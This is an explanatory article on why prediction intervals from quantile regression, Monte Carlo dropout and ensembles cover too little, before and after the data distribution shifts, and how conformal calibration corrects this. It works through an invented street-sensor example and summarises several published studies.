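# Undercoverage of quantile regression, Monte Carlo dropout and ensemble prediction intervals when the data distribution changes after training

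## What is a prediction interval, and how do the three neural methods build one?

A prediction interval is a range of values, computed for one input, that should contain an unknown outcome with a stated probability. For example, a forecast might give a 90% probability that tomorrow's maximum temperature will lie between 14 and 19 °C. Neural networks for regression (predicting a number rather than a category) normally output a single number, but three common methods produce a range. Quantile regression trains the network to output the two ends of the range. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs one network many times with random parts of it switched off and uses the scatter of the outputs as the uncertainty. An ensemble uses the scatter between the outputs of several separately trained networks.

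Prediction intervals from all three methods often contain the true value less frequently than they should. This is called undercoverage, and it tends to get worse when the data in use differ from the training data. It is hard to say how much worse, and for which method, without specifying exactly what is counted and how the interval was built. How the interval was built is harder to specify, because "MC dropout interval" and "ensemble interval" each refer to at least two quite different things.

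The following example and all its sensor figures are invented. A city hangs cheap fine-particle sensors on lamp posts. Each sensor shines light through the air and measures how much of it the particles scatter. A neural network then estimates the particle concentration, in micrograms per cubic metre, from this signal, the temperature and the humidity. The city's engineers train the network on one summer of data from a sensor and an accurate reference instrument placed side by side, then keep using it in winter.

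### Coverage, width and the Winkler score

The person building a prediction interval first chooses the probability that it should contain the outcome. This nominal level is usually written 1 − α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1.

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) compute this share over the test examples. If the reference reading lies inside the sensor's 90% interval in 83 of 100 hours, coverage is 83%, which is 7 points below the intended 90%.

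Some of that could be luck. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, treat the count of hits like a count of coin tosses, which gives the measured coverage a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / N) for N test cases. With 100 hours that is 3 points. They accept a method as long as its coverage is no more than 1.645 standard errors below the nominal level, so here the bar sits at about 85%, and the sensor fails. With 10,000 hours the allowance shrinks to half a point. (The formula supposes that hits and misses are independent. Neighbouring hours usually aren't, so for a real sensor the margin should be wider.)

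Authors differ on whether too much coverage is also a fault. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, call an interval method valid if its coverage is at least 1 − α, while Gustafsson and colleagues use "perfectly calibrated" only when coverage equals 1 − α exactly.

A method can reach full coverage by always giving an interval from zero to infinity, so a second measure, width, is also needed. Width is the distance between the two ends of an interval, usually averaged over the test set. If the sensor's intervals for two different hours are [12, 24] and [30, 50], the widths are 12 and 20 and the mean width is 16.

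The Winkler score puts both into one number. For an interval with lower end L and upper end U it is

W = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth lies outside the interval),

and lower is better. At the 90% level 2/α is 20. Take the interval [12, 24] again. A reference reading of 18 gives a score of 12, the bare width. A reading of 27 misses by 3 and gives 12 + 20 × 3 = 72.

The factor 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval, makes the best long-run score go to the interval that leaves 5% of outcomes beyond each end, as a 90% interval with equal tails should. Raising the upper end by one small unit adds one unit to the score in every hour, but removes 20 units in the hours when the truth lies above the upper end. The two effects balance when the truth lies above it in one hour out of 20, which is 5%, or α/2. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. A score is called proper if a forecaster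 does best by reporting the distribution the outcomes really come from. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out this idea in general form.

A good Winkler score does not guarantee good coverage, though. Suppose the true value falls outside the interval [12, 24] by one unit in three of ten hours. The mean score is 12 + 0.3 × 20 = 18, with 70% coverage. An interval of width 18 that never misses also scores 18, with 100% coverage. Schweizer and colleagues found the plain score too lenient on undercoverage and added an extra penalty for it.

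Coverage for a whole test set is an average, so it can hide low coverage on some inputs. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 hours, 800 of them dry and 200 humid. If 90% intervals cover 95% of the dry hours and 70% of the humid ones, they contain 760 + 140 = 900 true values, and overall coverage is exactly 90%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey, distinguishes marginal coverage, the average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, a stronger property that must hold for every input.

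Coverage within a subgroup, such as the humid hours, lies between coverage over all inputs and coverage at a single input, and it is easy to count. Coverage at a single input is the share of outcomes that would fall inside the interval if exactly the same signal, temperature and humidity occurred many times. It is hard to measure because real data rarely repeat an input even once, but one can compute it in a simulation or approximate it by grouping similar inputs.

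### Noise and model uncertainty

The true concentration can differ from the prediction because two hours with identical signal, temperature and humidity can have different particle concentrations. The particles differ in size and colour, and the sensor records neither. This variation in concentration would remain even if the engineers knew the true average relation between inputs and concentration. It is called noise uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty.

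Some conditions, such as hours above 35 °C, were rare in the summer's data. Many curves fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for those conditions. Uncertainty about which curve is right is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and measurements from a longer, hotter summer would reduce it.

Gillis and Trappenberg argue that the split between the two parts is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can belong to either part depending on the class of model and its inputs. If the sensor also measured particle size, for example, a network could learn some of what was previously noise. The split is still usable for a fixed model and a fixed set of inputs. To achieve its stated coverage, an interval has to be wide enough for both parts.

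### Quantile regression

The 95% quantile of a distribution is the value that 95% of outcomes do not exceed. A 90% interval with equal tails therefore runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of the outcome, given the input. One could sort thousands of outcomes at the same input and read off both values, but this is impossible when each input has only one outcome. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, describes how to express the quantile instead as the value that minimises a loss function. This approach dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries for the median. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended it to other quantiles in linear models, and the same loss function has since been used to train neural networks.

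This is the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a guess a and an outcome y, it equals

τ × (y − a) if y is at or above a,
(1 − τ) × (a − y) if y is below a.

Take τ = 0.95 and a guess of 40. An outcome of 50 costs 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and an outcome of 30 costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Guessing too low is 19 times as expensive as guessing too high, so the cheapest guess is a high one. How high? Write F(a) for the share of outcomes below a, and raise the guess by a tiny amount d. Every outcome below a now costs (1 − τ)d more, and every outcome above it costs τd less. The average loss changes by

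(1 − τ) × F(a) × d − τ × (1 − F(a)) × d = (F(a) − τ) × d.

When F(a), the share of outcomes below the guess a, is less than τ, the derivative of the expected loss is negative, so raising the guess lowers the expected loss. The derivative is positive once F(a) exceeds τ. The expected loss is therefore smallest where F(a) = τ, which makes a the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, and the best guess is the median.

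Quantile regression gives the network two outputs, L(x) and U(x), for each input x. Training minimizes the sum, over the training data, of the pinball loss for L at level α/2 and the pinball loss for U at level 1 − α/2. The interval for a new input is [L(x), U(x)]. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, and the width can vary with the input, so humid hours can get wider intervals than dry ones.

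The sum of the two pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α, is exactly the Winkler score. A quantile network therefore trains on the same measure that many comparisons later use to evaluate it, while dropout networks and ensembles generally train on other losses.

The construction has some practical weaknesses:

- The nominal level is part of the training. Dewolf and colleagues point out that a user who wants 95% in place of 90% has to retrain.
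- They also warn that the relevant quantiles lie in the tails, where data are thin. Of 1,000 summer hours only about 50 should lie below the lower curve and 50 above the upper one, and those few have to fix the position of the curves for all temperatures and humidities.
- Nothing in the loss forces L below U. In the version that Schweizer and colleagues use, with 99 quantiles at once, the curves may cross.

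For linear models, Koenker gives a guarantee on the training data. If the model has p coefficients and n data points, the share of points strictly below the fitted line is at most τ and at least τ − p/n (barring coincidences in the data). With 4 coefficients and 1,000 hours of data, the share is at most 0.4 percentage points below τ. A network may well have more weights than training points, and the lower limit in a bound of that form would then be negative and therefore useless.

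Gustafsson and colleagues note that a quantile network represents only noise, one of the two sources of uncertainty. Training fits L and U to the spread of the outcomes in the training data. Where there are no training data, the loss does not constrain the two curves, so the gap between them depends on how the network extrapolates and may be wide or narrow.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout started as a training trick against overfitting. At every training step the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that no unit can rely too much on particular others. Normally engineers turn this off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to leave it on:

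1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask that decides which units go to zero, and compute the output. Repeat this T times with fresh masks, which gives outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. Schweizer and colleagues use T = 100.
3. Take the mean of the T outputs, ȳ, as the prediction.
4. Compute the variance s² = (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)² + v, where v is a variance for the noise.
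5. Form the interval ȳ ± z × s. For a 90% interval z is 1.645, the value for a normal distribution.

The last step uses a normal distribution for convenience. Gal and Ghahramani expected the distribution of outputs to have several peaks, which a mean and a variance describe only roughly. Another option is to take the 5% and 95% quantiles of the T outputs instead, but this leaves out v.

The scatter of the outputs has a Bayesian interpretation. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible given the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation to the posterior of a related model, a deep Gaussian process. This approximation is a distribution over weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns. Under this interpretation, each dropout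 mask gives a random draw from the plausible networks, and the scatter between draws is model uncertainty.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) objected to the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas engineers often set the dropout rate by hand. They found it more plausible to interpret dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

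In the original derivation, the noise variance v is 2Nλ/(pl²), where N is the number of training points, λ the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), p the probability of keeping a unit and l a length scale that expresses prior beliefs about how quickly the function varies. None of these values depends on the input, so v is the same for a dry hour as for a humid one. Dewolf and colleagues describe a later variant, by Kendall and Gal, in which the network has a second output for the noise variance at each input, and v is the average of this output over the T passes.

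### Deep ensembles

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues builds the noise in from the start. Each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)),

averaged over the training data. This is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. The first term makes large variances costly. The second makes errors costly, but less so where the variance is large. The cheapest variance at any input is the squared error one should expect there, so σ²(x) becomes an estimate of the noise.

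The next step is to train M such networks, five by default, which differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the training examples. Each sees the whole training set. The usual practice with ensembles of decision trees is to give each member its own random resample of the data, but in the tests of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that made the results worse. (The recipe also has an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which brought no significant gain on their regression benchmarks.)

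Finally, treat the M normal distributions as one mixture with equal weights and replace the mixture by a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance:

μ̄(x) = (1/M) Σ μₘ(x),
s²(x) = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))².

The interval is μ̄ ± z × s, as before. The first part of s² is the average of the predicted variances and represents noise. The second is the variance of the predicted means and represents model uncertainty. All five networks should predict nearly the same mean where the data determine the curve well, but their means can differ more elsewhere.

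Suppose that, for one hour, the five sensor networks predict means of 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32, and their predicted variances average 23. The means average 30 and have a variance of 2, so the total variance is 25 and the standard deviation s is 5. The 90% interval is 30 ± 8.2, or roughly [21.8, 38.2].

### Two intervals under one name

Many people leave out the predicted variances so that they can use ordinary networks with one output. They train five networks on squared error and build the interval from the variance of the five predictions. In the sensor example, this reduces s from 5 to √2 and the interval shrinks to 30 ± 2.3. If the true readings in such hours follow a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 5, this nominal 90% interval covers only about 36% of them, even though the data distribution hasn't changed since training, because the interval leaves out the larger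 part of the variance.

The same thing happened on real data when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried the spread-only version on a dataset for predicting songs' release years. With five networks, the 80% interval contained 20% of the test observations. The version with predicted variances was well calibrated on the same data.

Adding networks does not fix this, because more members give a steadier estimate of the model uncertainty but still leave out the noise. On a benchmark of Boston house prices, the spread-only ensemble had an average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 17.3 with five networks and 10.6 with ten, while a single network with a variance output reached 2.6. The exception among the ten datasets was data from a naval propulsion plant, where the typical error of both versions rounded to 0.00. There the spread-only ensembles did as well as the full method, as one would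 expect for a target with almost no noise.

MC dropout has the same two versions, one with v and one without. Gal and Ghahramani's formula includes this noise term, but later descriptions sometimes omit it. For example, Gillis and Trappenberg describe the variance of the dropout passes as the estimate of predictive uncertainty and do not mention v.

Schweizer and colleagues build both their dropout and ensemble intervals from the scatter of the predictions alone. In a synthetic test dominated by measurement noise, their raw dropout intervals undercovered severely, which they attribute to the mismatch between this scatter and the noise. They suggest combining the scatter with a noise estimate as a promising direction for future work, although the original deep ensemble method already combined the two.

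| Interval | What sets its width | Noise | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | two trained outputs, L(x) and U(x) | yes, varies with the input | no |
| MC dropout, spread only | scatter of T passes | no | yes |
| MC dropout, original formula | scatter of T passes plus a constant | yes, the same for all inputs | yes |
| MC dropout with a variance output | scatter of T passes plus average predicted variance | yes, varies with the input | yes |
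| Ensemble, spread only | variance of M predictions | no | yes |
| Deep ensemble, original recipe | variance of M means plus average predicted variance | yes, varies with the input | yes |

A "yes" in the table means that the formula has a term for that kind of uncertainty, though the term may be too small. When a publication reports that dropout or ensemble intervals undercover after a change in the data, the reader first needs to know which row's formula it used, because a spread-only interval can be far too narrow even when the data haven't changed. All six rows are raw intervals. Any of them can be followed by conformal calibration, a separate step that resets the width using errors on held-out data.

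### How the data can change

Each hour of sensor data consists of inputs x (signal, temperature, humidity) and an outcome y (the true concentration). Two things determine the distribution of the data, and either can change: how often each combination of inputs occurs, and how y depends on x, including the noise.

If only the distribution of the inputs changes, the change is called a covariate shift. The engineers fitted the sensor network on data from between 15 and 35 °C, but in January the temperature is around zero and the air is damp. A given signal at a given temperature and humidity still goes with the same concentrations, but the network now has to work with combinations that were rare or absent in its training data.

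If the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, the shift is called a conditional shift, or concept drift. For example, people burn wood in winter, and smoke particles are smaller than summer dust and scatter light differently. The same signal, at the same temperature and humidity, then corresponds to a different concentration. A covariate shift appears in the inputs, so the engineers could notice it by plotting the temperatures. To notice a conditional shift, they generally need true outcomes, so they would have to take the reference instrument back to the lamp post.

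Non-stationarity means that the distribution changes over time. The change can be gradual or sudden, and it can affect the inputs, the relation between the inputs and the output, or both. For example, dust settles on the sensor's lens and weakens the signal a little every week, the seasons change, or a new bypass takes traffic off the street. Non-stationarity is the norm in forecasting, where a model learns from the past of a series to predict its future.

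Real shifts are often hard to classify. Gustafsson and colleagues give the example of a medical model trained on data from one large urban hospital in 2020 and used in 2023 on patients from both the city and the countryside. The patients differ, which is at least a covariate shift, and the relation between scans and diagnoses may also have changed over the three years. The classification also depends on the model's inputs. If the sensor could record the share of wood smoke in the air, that share would become another input, the relation between all inputs and the concentration could stay the same, and the same winter would count as a covariate shift.

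## How well do the intervals cover before anything changes?

To measure the effect of a shift, one needs a baseline, which is the coverage on fresh data from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the sensor's 90% intervals contain 80% of the reference readings from new summer hours and 75% of those from January. Coverage in January is 15 percentage points below the nominal 90%, but the winter accounts for only 5 of those points.

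Even before the data distribution changes, intervals from all three methods often cover less than the nominal level, though for different reasons. Quantile regression tends to overfit its training data. Many of the low figures for dropout and ensembles come from intervals based only on the spread of the models' predictions, which leave out the noise in the data. Conformal prediction, a calibration step, corrects both problems as long as the distribution stays the same.

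### Why a learned quantile covers too little

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that quantile regression undercovers even in a favourable setting. The outcome is a linear function of d independent, normally distributed inputs plus noise. The model is also linear, so it can represent the true quantile exactly, and there are more training examples than coefficients.

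Their theorem concerns a single upper quantile, which covers an outcome if the outcome lies at or below it. (They write α for the quantile level. The formula below uses τ, because α already stands for the share of outcomes that an interval may miss.) When d and the number of training examples n are both large and d/n is small, a learned τ-quantile with τ above 1/2 covers about

τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n

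of new outcomes. With τ = 0.9 and ten training examples per input, d/n is 0.1. The loss is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the quantile covers about 86% of outcomes where it should cover 90%. In simulations with 100 inputs, the formula was accurate at τ = 0.8 for almost all ratios up to d/n = 0.5. At 0.9 and 0.95 it was accurate only for small ratios.

A two-sided interval loses more coverage. The upper end of a 90% interval is a 95% quantile, which loses 0.45 × d/n, and by symmetry the lower end loses the same amount. Unless the curves cross, no outcome can lie beyond both ends, so the two losses add up to 0.9 × d/n. In the same example, the total loss is 9 points, so the interval covers about 81%.

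The learned line is too high for some inputs and too low for others, by similar amounts, but the effects on coverage don't cancel. Outcomes are denser just below a high quantile than just above it, so lowering the line loses more of them than raising it gains. For example, if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5, the true 90% quantile is 6.4 above the mean. A learned line that is 2.5 too high covers 96.3% of outcomes, a gain of 6.3 points, while one that is 2.5 too low covers 78.3%, a loss of 11.7. If each happens for half of the inputs, coverage is 87.3%.

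The same reasoning works for any noise distribution with a single peak. Write F for the share of noise values below a given point, f for the density, f′ for the slope of the density and q for the true quantile. A line that is off by e covers

F(q + e) ≈ F(q) + f(q) × e + ½ × f′(q) × e².

The middle term averages to zero over inputs because positive and negative errors cancel. The last term remains because e² is never negative, and it lowers coverage because the density falls in the upper tail. The loss of coverage is therefore proportional to the average squared error of the line, which is roughly proportional to d/n.

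This argument is about the line's slopes, but its intercept can also err, in either direction. Bai and colleagues show that normal noise makes the intercept slightly too low, while some other distributions make it too high, which offsets part of the lost coverage. With normal noise, τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, their formula for the intercept implies that errors in the slopes reduce coverage by about 3.3 percentage points and the error in the intercept reduces it by about 0.7. The terms that depend on the noise cancel in the sum, so the total loss is 4 points for any noise distribution.

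Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, ran a similar simulation with 300 training examples. With 15 or 30 inputs, the estimated 90% quantile covered visibly less than 90% of outcomes. With 90 inputs, the share of outcomes above it was more than twice the intended 10%. The formula of Bai and colleagues gives 22% for that case.

The formula also suggests correcting the undercoverage by training at a higher level than the one wanted. At d/n = 0.1, a quantile trained at 0.944 should cover about 90%. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level without the formula. They predict each training example from a fit to all the others and adjust the level until the quantile covers the intended share of outcomes. In their simulations this worked up to d/n = 0.1. At larger ratios even a level close to 1 undercovered, so they also had to penalize large coefficients.

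### Quantile networks

Bai and colleagues also studied linear models with more inputs than training examples. Gradient descent then finds a line that passes through every training outcome, so the pinball loss is zero at any quantile level. New outcomes fall above and below this line about equally often, so the "90% quantile" covers about 50% of them. By symmetry, a lower quantile is the same line, so the interval between the two has zero width.

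A large neural network has enough weights to come close to this. Bai and colleagues trained networks to estimate one-sided 90% quantiles on six real datasets, using 80% of each for training and the rest for testing. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units. In one variant of the wider network, training changed only the last layer. The table gives coverage in per cent, averaged over eight runs.

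| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike sharing | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| School achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical survey 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical survey 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
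| Medical survey 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The 512-unit network's intervals cover between 63% and 88% of the true values, and they do worse than the 64-unit network's on every dataset. On the crime data, the 512-unit network has more than 300,000 weights for 1,599 examples.

One can't simply put the number of weights into the formula, though. The last layer of the wide network has 513 weights including its intercept, so on the crime data the formula would predict 77% coverage for the variant in the last column, which covered 88%. The theorem explains why a quantile network should tend to undercover, but it doesn't give the size of the error.

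The size of the shortfall also depends on how one trains the network. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, trained quantile networks with 64 units per hidden layer on eleven datasets, including the six in the table. They used dropout and weight decay and chose the number of training rounds by cross-validation to avoid overfitting. Their two-sided 90% intervals covered 88.5% on average. They also cite earlier work in which the coverage of 95% intervals from quantile networks ranged from the nominal level to well below 50%, depending on the training settings. Even without a shift, a quantile network's coverage can therefore fall short by 1 or 2 points or by more than 25, largely depending on how much it overfits.

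### Dropout and ensemble intervals without the noise

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured the coverage of 95% intervals on nine regression datasets. For the ensemble, they trained 40 ordinary networks with one output each and used the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the 40 predictions as the interval's endpoints. For MC dropout, they did the same with 200 passes through one network. These are the spread-only versions of both methods. Dewolf and colleagues call the ensemble version "naive".

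Ensemble coverage ranged from 39% to 92% across the nine datasets and averaged 63%. Dropout coverage ranged from 36% to 92% and averaged 60%. Coverage was between 9% and 27% for a variant that applied dropout only to the last layer. The textbook interval for ordinary linear regression averaged 94% coverage.

Linear regression did better because its interval includes the noise. The middle 95% of the 40 networks' predictions leaves out the noise and shows only roughly where a 41st network's prediction would fall.

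A rough calculation for their power-plant dataset shows how much this matters. Measured in standard deviations of the target, the average ensemble interval was 0.25 wide and covered 40% of the observed values. If the ensemble's predictions are normally distributed, that width implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the errors are also normally distributed, 40% coverage implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 for them, nearly four times as large. The linear regression intervals were 1.05 wide and covered 96%.

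The tuning did nothing to correct this. Kompa and colleagues followed the usual practice of picking the network settings that gave the smallest prediction errors on validation data, regardless of interval width.

Leaving noise out of the intervals doesn't explain all of their undercoverage. The naval propulsion data contain almost no noise, and the dropout intervals had their best coverage there, at 92%. But the ensemble intervals covered only 80%, so the members' predictions must have varied too little relative to their errors.

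Kompa and colleagues report in their abstract that coverage "is not maintained on out-of-distribution data". They tested this only on image classification, where the output is a set of possible labels and not an interval, using rotated or shifted digits and corrupted photographs. All their regression results come from unshifted data, so the 63% and 60% are baseline figures and don't show the effect of a distribution shift.

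### A case with no noise

*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) tested dropout and ensembles with neural operators, which are networks that replace slow physics solvers. The networks took the heat sources, conductivity and cooling of a computer chip as input and predicted the temperature at each point of a 32 × 32 grid. The data had no measurement noise because the "true" temperatures came from a conventional solver, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

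At a stated target of 90%, MC dropout with 50 passes covered 77.2% of grid points and an ensemble of five networks covered 52.4%. Chin formed both intervals as the mean plus or minus two standard deviations of the predictions, which for a normal distribution is a 95% interval. A 90% interval would use 1.645 standard deviations and cover even less, so the real shortfall is larger.

Part of the ensemble's shortfall comes from having only five members. If the true temperature were distributed like the prediction of a sixth network, with normal scatter, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean, estimated from five predictions, would cover it only 82% of the time if the variance is computed by dividing by five, or 86% if by four. These figures come from the t-distribution, which allows for the error in a standard deviation estimated from few values. The remaining 30 points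 or so must have another cause. All five networks were trained on the same 800 examples, so they probably make similar errors, and shared errors don't increase the spread of their predictions.

This is one experiment with one chip layout, so the exact percentages don't generalize far. But it shows that a spread-only interval can be much too narrow even when there is no noise to leave out.

### Split conformal prediction

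Conformal prediction doesn't try to work out how uncertain a network should be. It measures how large the network's errors are on data that the network hasn't seen, and sets the width accordingly. The simplest form, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set with n examples.
2. Train the network on the training set only, and then leave it unchanged.
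3. Compute the size of the error, |y − ŷ(x)|, for each calibration example.
4. Sort the n errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it Q.
5. For a new input, output the interval ŷ(x) ± Q.

Suppose the engineers set aside 19 summer hours. In micrograms per cubic metre, the sorted errors of the sensor network are

0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 4.9, 5.4, 6.0, 6.8, 7.9, 11.5.

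For a 90% interval, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th error is 7.9. If the network predicts 30 for a new hour, the interval is [22.1, 37.9].

The new hour will also have an error, bringing the total to 20. If the 20 hours are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error has a 1/20 chance of taking each rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than 7.9, which happens when it is among the 18 smallest of the 20. The probability is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

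This argument does not require normal noise, a good network or a large sample. A bad network has large calibration errors, so its intervals are wide, but they still cover 90%. Coverage can be slightly above the nominal level because of the rounding in step 4. Romano and colleagues show that, in general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The calibration set has to be large enough for the chosen coverage level. A 95% interval from the same 19 hours would use the 19th error, 11.5. A 99% interval would need a 20th error, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration errors.

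The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. With any one set of 19 hours, the finished sensor's long-run coverage can be well above or below 90%. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of this coverage across calibration sets is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration errors and about 1 point with 1,000.

### Conformalized quantile regression

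Split conformal intervals have the same width for every input, so they can cover too few of the humid hours and too many of the dry ones. Romano and colleagues therefore developed conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which combines the method with quantile regression, whose intervals can vary in width.

CQR first trains the two curves L(x) and U(x) on the training set. For each calibration example it then computes the score

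E = the larger of L(x) − y and y − U(x).

E is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, with a minus sign if the outcome lies inside. The method sorts the scores, picks Q using the same rule for k, and outputs the interval [L(x) − Q, U(x) + Q].

Suppose 14 of the 19 calibration outcomes lie inside the sensor's raw 90% intervals and the other five lie outside by 0.4, 1.0, 1.8, 2.9 and 6.0. The 14 outcomes inside have negative scores, which come first when the scores are sorted, so the 18th score is 2.9. Every interval grows by 2.9 at each end, so a raw interval of [12, 24] becomes [9.1, 26.9]. If the raw intervals had been too wide, the 18th score would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk.

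The rank argument applies to the scores as it did to the errors, so CQR has the same guarantee. That guarantee is still for average coverage over all inputs. Because CQR adds the same amount to every interval, humid hours can remain undercovered if the quantile curves are inaccurate specifically for those hours.

The same procedure can be applied to dropout and ensemble intervals. It divides each calibration error by the scatter s of the predictions at that input, takes the k-th smallest ratio as Q, and outputs ŷ ± Q × s. Q replaces the multiplier of 1.645 from the normal distribution. In the earlier sensor example, the spread-only ensemble had a scatter of √2, while the outcomes had a standard deviation of 5. If all hours were like that one, a large calibration set would give a multiplier of about 5.8, and the interval would widen from 30 ± 2.3 to the correct 30 ± 8.2.

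### Coverage after calibration

Romano and colleagues divided each dataset's outcomes by their mean absolute value and averaged their results over eleven datasets and 20 random splits of each. At the 90% level, CQR with a neural network covered 90.05%, compared with 88.5% for the raw quantile network. Its intervals were also slightly shorter, with an average length of 1.40 against 1.49, even though CQR trained on only half of the available data. They were shorter partly because the calibration step can shrink intervals that are too wide, and partly because Romano and colleagues tuned the underlying network's quantile levels by cross-validation, which they didn't do for the raw version. Split conformal prediction around an ordinary network covered 89.9%, but its intervals were much longer, with an average length of 2.16.

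Gibbs and colleagues compared two-sided 90% intervals from linear models on the crime data and on data about how often readers share news articles. They used small training sets, of 400 and 200 examples, so that the number of inputs would matter. Plain quantile regression undercovered more as they added inputs, while CQR and all the other corrections they tried reached the target. CQR had to set aside a quarter of the examples for calibration. The methods Gibbs and colleagues propose don't need this split, and two of them, one that adjusts the quantile level and one that adds a constant, gave the shortest intervals among the methods with correct coverage.

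In Chin's chip experiment, split conformal prediction covered 88.9% of grid points, and the version that divides by the dropout scatter covered 89.1%. Both are slightly below 90%, which doesn't contradict the guarantee. The calibration set had 200 temperature fields, and neighbouring points in a field have similar errors, so there were far fewer independent errors than grid points. If each field contributed only one independent error, coverage should vary by about 2 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

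The interval widths in this experiment are less credible than the coverage. Chin reports an average width of 0.021 for the raw dropout intervals and 0.019 for the calibrated ones. But calibration multiplies the same scatter by a constant, and a constant that raises coverage from 77% to 89% ought to make the intervals wider. (The method also adds a small constant to the scatter, which could explain the discrepancy only if it isn't so small.)

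All these experiments split their data at random, which makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable, so theory predicts near-nominal coverage. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) also found this in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, where their conformal methods had at least 94.6% coverage on each of seven engineering datasets under a random split, at a nominal 95%. The city's engineers have no such assurance if they calibrate in summer and predict in January, because winter errors may be larger than summer errors. The new error would then no longer be equally likely to take each of the 20 ranks.

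## How does a change in the data turn into lost coverage?

Winter can make the sensor network read too low or too high on average, which is bias, or make its errors scatter more widely around their average. We can calculate how each change affects coverage without knowing how the network produced its intervals.

### A formula for coverage after a change

Suppose the 90% interval is the prediction ± 1.645σ, and that after the change the errors (truth minus prediction) are normally distributed with mean bσ and standard deviation kσ. Then b is the bias in units of σ, and k is the ratio of the actual scatter to the scatter the interval allows for. A calibrated interval has b = 0 and k = 1.

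The interval contains the truth when the error lies between −1.645σ and 1.645σ. Subtracting the mean and dividing by kσ turns the error into a standard normal variable, so

coverage = Φ((1.645 − b)/k) − Φ((−1.645 − b)/k),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. For quantile and conformal intervals, take the midpoint as the prediction and the half-width divided by 1.645 as σ.

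| Bias b | Scatter k | Coverage | Truth above the interval | Truth below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 86% | 13% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 74% | 26% | under 1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 1 | 36% | 64% | under 1% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

A bias of 0.5σ lowers coverage by only 4 percentage points, because the interval gains outcomes at one end while losing them at the other. A bias of 1σ lowers it by 16 points. Extra scatter moves outcomes out of the interval at both ends, so coverage falls by 3.5 points at k = 1.1 and by 7 at k = 1.2. At b = 2, the average outcome lies outside the interval, and more scatter raises coverage slightly, from 36% to 40%, because it brings some outcomes back in.

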